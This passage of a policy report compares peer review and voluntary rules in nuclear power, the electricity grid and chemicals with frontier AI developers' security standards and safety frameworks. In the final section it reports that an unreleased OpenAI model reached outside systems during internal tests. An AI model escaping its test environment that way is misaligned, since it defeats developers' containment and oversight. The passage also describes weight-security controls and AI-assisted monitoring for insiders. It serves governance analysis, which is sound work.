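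None of INPO's forms of leverage had brought about lasting change by then. NEIL had been entitled to the evaluation reports since November 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer. The NRC had more power but had also used little of it. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that it ordered the shutdown because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

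Even with the plant closed, INPO struggled to influence the company. It set up a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without reviewing it properly with them. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted.

In his January letter, Pate blamed senior management and wrote that operators had become scapegoats while nobody at head office seemed to have been held to account. He asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, every member of the board and the NRC's top officials. Each had some power over the company that INPO lacked. Austin wrote in his covering note that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on management's behalf. By then the company had hired 29 people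 from outside for its nuclear organisation.

The NRC decided what had to change before the reactors could run again. Its chairman, Zech (1988), told Congress that this meant substantial changes in personnel, working relationships and procedures throughout the company. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine. Most of the financial pressure therefore came from keeping the plant closed, which INPO had no power to do.

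### What the performance figures can show

US plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63 per cent of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures. A slightly different measure, the share of a plant's capacity that is available, was above 93 per cent at the end of 2024.

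No one can say how much of this is due to INPO. Every US operator joined, so there are no American plants outside the scheme for comparison. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners replaced worn-out equipment such as steam generators. Competition in some electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep reactors running. Place himself told Gallier that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. High output is only indirect evidence of safety, since a plant can run for years with a hidden defect.

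INPO's work on narrower problems offers better clues. Failures of main generators caused about two unplanned reactor shutdowns a year until the number rose to around five in 2003. INPO began specialist visits in 2004, stopped them once performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 when reliability problems returned. This pattern is consistent with the visits having helped, but INPO steps in when figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to improve somewhat without help.

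Outsiders also have to rely on INPO's account of its recent progress. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as forerunners of more serious ones, by 2030. In its chapter of the NRC report, dated January 2025, it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place said that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were modest, but INPO does not publish the plant-level results others would need to check.

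A plant can have a serious problem even when the industry's averages are good, as Davis-Besse in Ohio did. In 2002 workers there found that boric acid from leaking reactor cooling water had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid is part of the barrier that keeps the cooling water in. INPO blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture and called the discovery a defining moment for the industry.

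INPO wrote in 2007 that no station had received its worst rating, a 5, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive a 5 in the years just before its corrosion was discovered, although Peach Bottom had received one for less visible physical damage. Leaks like the one at Davis-Besse had caused notable events since the early 1980s, but INPO began its specialist visits on the subject only in 2003. Evaluators who are good at spotting careless work can still miss corrosion that nobody at the plant has investigated.

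INPO spread the lesson quickly. It issued a report in 2002 and asked every US station to discuss the case with its managers, regularly assess its own respect for safety, and resolve abnormal conditions that it could not readily explain. By 2007 all the stations had acted on the recommendations, and INPO's teams had checked their work. Few regulators could ask for a change in attitudes this way, though such a change is hard to verify.

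### The same method across borders

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 convinced operators worldwide that they, too, depended on one another. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which works through regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include stations in Canada, Romania, South Africa and China. WANO's review teams have about 18 to 25 people and use the same criteria as INPO's teams. The two organisations publish these criteria jointly.

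WANO, however, has much less leverage. NEIL's insurance terms and the NRC's powers apply only in the United States, and operators elsewhere are not part of the Price-Anderson scheme. A treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, pools money between countries, but it would add only about $57 million after an accident in the United States, compared with the $15 billion that American reactor owners would have to provide. Chief executives who answer to different governments and shareholders also have less reason to fear one another's disapproval.

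In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator belonged to WANO. Reviews at the time concentrated on how well people ran and maintained a plant. INPO's 2007 list of review subjects included operations, engineering and training but not emergency preparedness, and INPO described WANO's reviews of US plants as similar to its own. A team could therefore approve of how a plant operated without asking whether the site could survive a flood.

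WANO's members agreed after the accident to review plants more often and to examine more subjects. In the United States, each station had a WANO review about every six years in 2007. The present schedule calls for one about every four years, and the subjects include emergency preparedness and fire protection. WANO is also adopting a version of INPO's continuous monitoring, with help from staff on loan from INPO. These reforms address gaps in what reviewers examine, but they don't give WANO a way to compel an operator that resists.

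International politics also limits the exchange. Gallier reports that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. INPO intends to give WANO all its main guidance and reports on operating events, but increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what it can share.

### From reactors to AI developers

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources to deal with emerging risks. Five of its seven recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The other two are for national regulators.

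Their choice of industries favours that conclusion, because they picked two in which they consider consortia to have been key to improving safety. Both industries also have powerful regulators. An industry that tried peer review and failed, or had no regulator, would be a harder test. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US commission that investigated it considered recommending a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

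AI developers also compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas many US utilities served separate territories when INPO began. Competition already complicates INPO's work with companies designing new reactors. Some want to protect their intellectual property, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with them. It has had little contact with others. AI developers would probably be at least as reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their systems.

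INPO and WANO mainly review safety and operations, and the subjects they list do not include theft or deliberate attack. When one plant discovers that a valve fails under certain conditions, every plant with the same valve benefits from hearing about it. Sharing security flaws is riskier because attackers can adapt to what they learn. If an AI developer reported that its monitoring missed a certain way of copying model weights, a thief who saw the report could use the method against every company that had not yet fixed the flaw.

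AI developers can still share security lessons, since the same attackers may target several of them and a warning can help them all. INPO already separates general lessons, which go to all members, from the details of individual evaluations. The common standards body that AI companies are planning would also have to control when and to whom it released even general lessons about security flaws. INPO's openness to the industry would be a liability here, because a spy would need to recruit only one participant. More than 4,000 people attend INPO's seminars and working meetings in an average year, in addition to the hundreds who join its reviews.

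## Electricity and chemicals: voluntary rules before, beside and after the law

The US utilities that review one another's reactors have always been subject to a federal regulator. The companies that run North America's high-voltage grid agreed on reliability rules together, but for almost four decades no regulator could enforce them, and each company decided how closely to follow them. Chemical manufacturers later tried a similar voluntary approach to pollution and safety. Because US law required them to report their toxic emissions, researchers could compare the companies that took part with those that did not.

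### How the grid's voluntary rules failed

Power companies connect their networks so they can help one another in a shortage, but these connections also let a fault in one network spread to others. On 9 November 1965 a fault in Ontario spread within minutes and left about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without power. In 1968 the industry founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write common operating rules, but the council could not punish companies that broke them.

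In the 1990s, competition made the rules more expensive to follow. A company that turned down a profitable sale to avoid overloading a line lost the profit, while its competitors shared the benefit of a stable grid. NERC asked Congress to make the standards enforceable, but the legislation stalled.

On 14 August 2003 the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without the operators noticing. Several of the company's lines then sagged into trees that it had not cut back. The failures spread, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, including the duty to warn neighbouring operators of trouble. Since the rules already covered much of what went wrong, the task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties. The blackout doesn't show how common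 such violations were, but failures at only a few companies were enough to cause it.

### Industry drafts the standards and a regulator enforces them

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put an industry body in charge of binding standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards took effect in June 2007.

Industry specialists still write the drafts. NERC publishes each one for comment and puts it to a vote of grid owners, generators, large customers and other groups. A draft needs a two-thirds majority to pass. If NERC's board then adopts the standard, FERC can approve it or send it back. FERC cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem.

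Regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which the 2005 law capped at $1 million per violation per day. ReliabilityFirst is one of six such bodies, and its authority comes from NERC and FERC, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. NERC also answers to FERC and must file an assessment of its own work every five years, as it did in 2024 with its *Five-Year Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessment Report*.

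NERC's security rules are called the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, and FERC approved the first of them in 2008. A company sorts its computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how badly their failure or misuse could affect the grid. Many requirements are prescriptive. For its more important systems, for example, a company must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and repeat staff background checks every seven years. An auditor can easily verify both, but a company that does both may still be unable to keep out a skilled attacker.

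FERC can speed up a slow process by ordering a standard. In April 2013 someone fired rifles at transformers in the Metcalf substation in California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. The resulting standard, CIP-014, legally requires owners of the most critical substations to have an unaffiliated party review their security plans. An owner can reject the reviewer's advice but must record why.

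NERC also still publishes non-binding guidance, which power companies can ignore. After a freeze cut off electricity in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that power plants protect their equipment against the cold, and NERC issued a guideline. Many plants were still unprepared in February 2021, when another freeze left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power. Binding cold-weather standards followed. For ten years, the owners of these plants had not followed advice that carried no penalty, even though they knew the hazard and had a regulator with real powers over them.

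### Peer review beside the audits

Many grid companies also invite peer reviews through a separate body, the North American Transmission Forum. Teams of about 20 people, mostly specialists from other member companies, spend a week at the host utility. In its own account in T&D World's *Grid*, the Forum describes the mandatory standards as a minimum and the reviews as a way to go well beyond them.

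A NERC auditor checks whether a company meets the text of a standard, and the finding can lead to a penalty. The Forum's reviewers can also ask whether a practice works well, or examine a problem that no standard covers. They do similar jobs at their own companies, so they can suggest remedies from experience. Confidentiality encourages the host company to be frank, as it does in INPO's evaluations.

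The Forum had 16 members in 2006, the year before the standards became binding. It later grew to 74 members, which together operated about 80 per cent of the high-voltage lines in the United States and Canada. Binding rules evidently did not make peer review redundant. They may even have encouraged it, because a company that expects an audit has good reason to find its own problems first. But confidentiality also leaves outsiders with no results to examine, and the membership figures show only that companies consider the Forum worth joining.

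### Responsible Care in the 1990s

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

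According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), every member of the chemical industry's association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies had to organise rather than the results they had to achieve. For instance, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper.

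Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements. It relied on meetings where leading companies could embarrass or help the laggards. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

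Responsible Care had leadership and requirements, but weak verification and almost no enforcement, in the terms Mitch and colleagues use for compliance regimes. It is therefore a good test of what peer pressure can do by itself.

### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

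A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of alcohol, so the researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity before adding them up. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A plant's score was the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions. They averaged each company's plant scores, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked the average from year to year.

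The companies that joined tended to be bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. This is to be expected, since such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more, even compared with similar companies.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. Members started out dirtier, but that does not explain the difference, because the analysis allowed for it and dirty companies generally improved faster. In a second comparison, of total emissions before and after 1990, non-members increased their annual rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points and members by only about 2.

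The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power to detect an effect. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make members look dirtier at the start.

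King and Lenox suggested that the programme might also have led non-members to improve. Once the big companies had a badge of good conduct, campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies without one. If they were right, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade.

King and Lenox attributed this mainly to opportunism. A company with a poor record gains a lot from a respectable label, and it can keep the label without doing the work if nobody checks its work or penalizes failure. Membership can then hide bad performers among good ones. They added that the companies were protecting a shared reputation rather than clean air, and an association can defend a reputation by influencing public perception.

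Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the programme helped protect that reputation. After the industry's crisis, an accident at one chemical company did more damage to others than before, but this damage lessened once the programme existed. All members benefited, including any that had changed nothing at their plants.

King and Lenox noted that INPO's nuclear utilities were fewer than the chemical companies, competed less and had a regulator that could punish them. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company.

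### Adding outside certification

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, gradually added outside checks. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) traces the changes. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary peer review of companies' management systems, which did not look for legal violations or measure emissions. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007, and they have to renew their certification every three years. The council says the checks also cover security.

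King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the reform. Other studies addressed the separate question of whether the reform worked. The published version of the certification study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), tested certification's effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested its effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, had already studied the years before certification, looking at accidents instead of pollution.

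| Study | Question | Plants and years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Did members cut emissions faster? | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | No; some evidence that they were slower |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Did membership reduce accidents? | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Yes, by 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Did certification reduce emissions? | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No detectable effect |
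| Li and colleagues | Did certification reduce accidents? | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No detectable effect |

The accident result is the best evidence in the programme's favour. It fits the industry's motives, since members had more reason to press one another about accidents than about routine emissions. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while slightly higher emissions rarely do. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution pushed companies to join without affecting accidents in any other way. If that pressure also made managers more careful in general, which it could have, the estimate would be too high.

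Certification was supposed to supply the missing verification, but it had no apparent effect. One likely reason is that auditors confirm that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress but don't require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals can still be certified. Certification may also have had little left to add, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Accidents are also rare enough that a real but modest improvement could escape detection.

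### Federal security standards for chemical plants

Theft and sabotage became a bigger concern after the attacks of September 2001. By October 2002 Responsible Care had a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That programme could not bind companies outside the association. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which applied to any site with enough dangerous material.

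GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, describes how CFATS operated. Of roughly 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals, the government classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access control, staff vetting and computer security. The standards set goals and let each site choose how to meet them. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, were to visit every two years and could order corrections. They found problems such as missing background checks and intrusion alarms that nobody monitored.

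The government also checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against its terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. A match does not prove that someone planned an attack. Still, the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and companies could not do them alone because they have no access to the list.

C&EN's *US Senate passes bill to extend chemical facility security law* (2020) describes a bill that would have rewarded voluntary effort with fewer inspections for sites in a recognised industry programme. That would have made sense if membership reliably indicated good security. The certification studies give little reason to assume it does, although they measured pollution and accidents, not security.

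The legal authority for CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA told companies it could no longer inspect them or enforce their security plans, and encouraged them to keep their measures in place.

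Within four months of the programme's lapse, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that about 36,000 employees had not been vetted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. The agency had also missed hundreds of inspections. Congress had still not restored the programme by late 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

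No one knows how much security the high-risk sites have dropped since CFATS lapsed. CISA can no longer require sites to report, and it told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO tried to analyse the old inspection records but found them too unreliable to use. The lapse is a rare case of binding security rules disappearing, but it also ended most of the data collection needed to study how companies responded.

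### The voluntary visits that were left

CISA still had ChemLock, a free, voluntary service it had started in 2021, mainly for sites below the high-risk threshold. Any facility with dangerous chemicals could have CISA staff assess its security, run exercises and train employees. After the lapse, roughly 100 CFATS inspectors moved to ChemLock, the vice president of their union told Bloomberg Government (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

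Figures on how many sites used ChemLock are hard to find, but the incentives to take part were weak. *CFATS is Dead*, a commentary by the chemical security blogger Coyle, argued that companies needed some reward for participating. He suggested limiting participants' legal liability after a terrorist attack if they had met a minimum level of security. He also warned that ChemLock was an easy target for spending cuts because Congress had never specifically authorised it.

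The government soon proposed eliminating ChemLock in its 2026 budget, according to *Reader Comment* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The service survived in reduced form, but CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO found that CISA still offered training and written guidance but had stopped most on-site assessments. Most sites have therefore lost advisory visits as well as inspections.

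Companies also missed their contacts at CISA. Industry representatives told GAO that they had been able to discuss weaknesses openly with these officials, without fear of punishment, and that they no longer knew whom to call. GAO spoke to only six companies, which may not be typical, but their account suggests that officials with enforcement powers can win the kind of trust that people usually associate with confidential peer review.

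GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. DHS rejected the recommendation, saying it no longer had the legal framework under which the checks had operated.

### Law, advice and everything else that changed

The two industries' experience suggests that voluntary review is a poor substitute for law, and that binding rules need not weaken it. Grid companies joined the Transmission Forum in growing numbers after their standards became binding. ChemLock took on more work when the chemical rules lapsed, and then lost most of its visits. The difference may partly reflect who provides the reviewers. The Forum draws most of its reviewers from its own members, while ChemLock depended on a government that had lost interest in chemical security. Advice from a public agency can be as vulnerable to politics as regulation is, and may be easier to cut if no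 law requires it.

Industry funding has sustained Responsible Care for more than 35 years, but funding alone cannot make a programme effective. Evidence on emissions suggests that members did little extra when failure had no consequences, and evidence on certification suggests that outside checks add little if they examine only whether a company has procedures.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of any single rule. After the 2003 blackout, utilities improved their software, training and tree-cutting while NERC's standards were becoming law. The standards applied to the whole industry at once, leaving no unregulated companies for comparison. Chemical plants faced new air pollution laws in the 1990s, and the public could look up their emissions for the first time. King and Lenox partly avoided this problem by comparing members and non-members over the same years, but the two groups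 differed in ways that statistics can only partly correct.

Researchers could measure blackouts, emissions and accidents. As with the IAEA's missions, there is far less evidence of results for the security rules in both industries, CIP and CFATS. Results are even harder to measure for AI developers because a company may never discover that someone has copied its model weights, whereas a blackout is obvious.

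## Security guidance written for AI developers, and what the developers promise

Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published plenty of security guidance that AI developers can use. Most of it is a baseline for any organisation that builds or runs an AI system. The most demanding document, which assumes an attack by a leading state, is still a first draft. The large developers have also published their own frameworks, in which they promise more protection as their models become more dangerous.

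### General guidance from governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies and many companies use. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers computer systems of every kind and leaves many details to the user. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation decides which actions. The catalogue also doesn't assume a particular attacker. NIST made small additions in August 2025 and says it can now issue updates faster (NIST, 2025). Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical advice on protecting AI systems from development to deployment.

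The US National Security Agency and its foreign partners published advice in April 2024 for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. They recommended keeping model weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. That is sensible for developers too, but the advice does not set different levels of security for different kinds of attackers.

The British government issued a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and the standards body ETSI has since turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both use "shall" for what an organisation must do to claim compliance and "should" for recommendations, which gives an assessor specific requirements to test. But each organisation works out which attackers it faces, so a small chatbot supplier and a frontier developer could both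 comply while having very different levels of protection.

### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is far more specific and assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers and specialists from government. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though they don't necessarily endorse all of the text.

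The Task Force wants developers to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at SL5 now. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue that fills in some of the blanks and adds stricter instructions, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to change.

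Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility. The enclaves sit on a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Nobody can write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every program must first pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature. AI models run the experiments they design in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

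A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to stop a thief who has defeated every other defence. At one megabit per second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to get out. The limit also slows legitimate transfers, so anything too large has to travel between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The Task Force doesn't know whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to avoid this problem.

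The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It sorts employees into five tiers, lets only the top tier enter the secure areas unescorted, and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. There is also no reliable way to detect malicious material in training data when the attacker is sophisticated, and current AI chips lack some of the protection the draft calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor for part of their security.

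The draft borrows its building rules from those for US intelligence facilities but moves accreditation to the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager. The developer also decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5. An outside auditor could test many of the requirements, but these arrangements don't require a company to allow an audit.

The Appia Foundation may eventually supply criteria for that kind of audit. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as a body that OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards and existing frameworks into open, modular specifications that third parties can assess against. An assessor could then examine a data centre once, and several developers could reuse the evidence. The specifications are still only planned, and OpenAI's account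 doesn't state a security level or what kind of attacker they assume. Their value will depend on whether they test protection itself or, like the chemical industry's certificates, mainly check that procedures exist.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

In most developers' frameworks, the company promises to add certain protections if a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

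Anthropic reached the third level, ASL-3, that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the measures make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. But the company had just narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It reasoned that only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model, and that misuse by large numbers of outside users was the bigger danger. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent, despite their names.

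Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach in February. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and keeps that division.

Anthropic includes protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the industry. This protection would apply to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan is to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it would add experimental security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of intruders or disloyal insiders.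 The company no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that theft of its model weights won't lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

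These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This is more persuasive for pauses than for security, because good security protects a company's own weights whatever its competitors do, although a thief may steal a similar model from someone else. The argument is weakest when one developer is well ahead, because there is no similar model to steal. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has clear evidence of a significant lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay development or release until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

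Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead and whether its argument is strong enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that a promise to make a good argument means little when the company decides what counts as one. GovAI was more sympathetic because it thought admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It still worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

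### Who decides, and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for accepting the risks depends heavily on competitors posing similar ones, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version with a record of the changes.

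About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't judge the quality of the results. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. These reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, but they don't need any in computer security. They read a nearly complete report and may ask questions, but they have no right to inspect the systems that hold the weights.

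OpenAI leaves more to its executives. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The blog commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capability.

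OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It did so after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. The run restarted on 28 August. A voluntary framework can evidently delay a company's work and cost it money, but here OpenAI chose the measures and decided when they were sufficient.

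The other three large American developers made quite different promises in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind tied RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4, to particular capabilities, but offered them as recommendations for the whole field. Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed it could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. All three have since revised their frameworks.

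### Two attempts to grade the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025. It scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. Anthropic's policy was then two years old and had not yet been rewritten, as it was in February.

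A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so much of the shortfall was not due to unsolved technical problems. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer. The criteria come from an earlier paper with some of the same authors, which adapted them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Developers who reject those industries as a model would dispute the low scores, but the scores are still useful for comparing companies.

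The scores measure whether a company has made a promise, not how good the promise is or whether the company keeps it. Promises are also easy to write. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published a sample framework that any developer may copy, with blanks for the details.

The second grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is broader. It was released in July, and in it seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available by 3 June, including published documents, benchmark results and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and the experts chose their own weights, so the grades partly reflect the experts' priorities.

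| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | A change the index recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Restore the earlier commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Stop leadership from overriding the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Make clear who can halt a release, and add independent audit |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Set up a way to audit the framework |
| xAI | F | D | Tie capability thresholds to binding protections |

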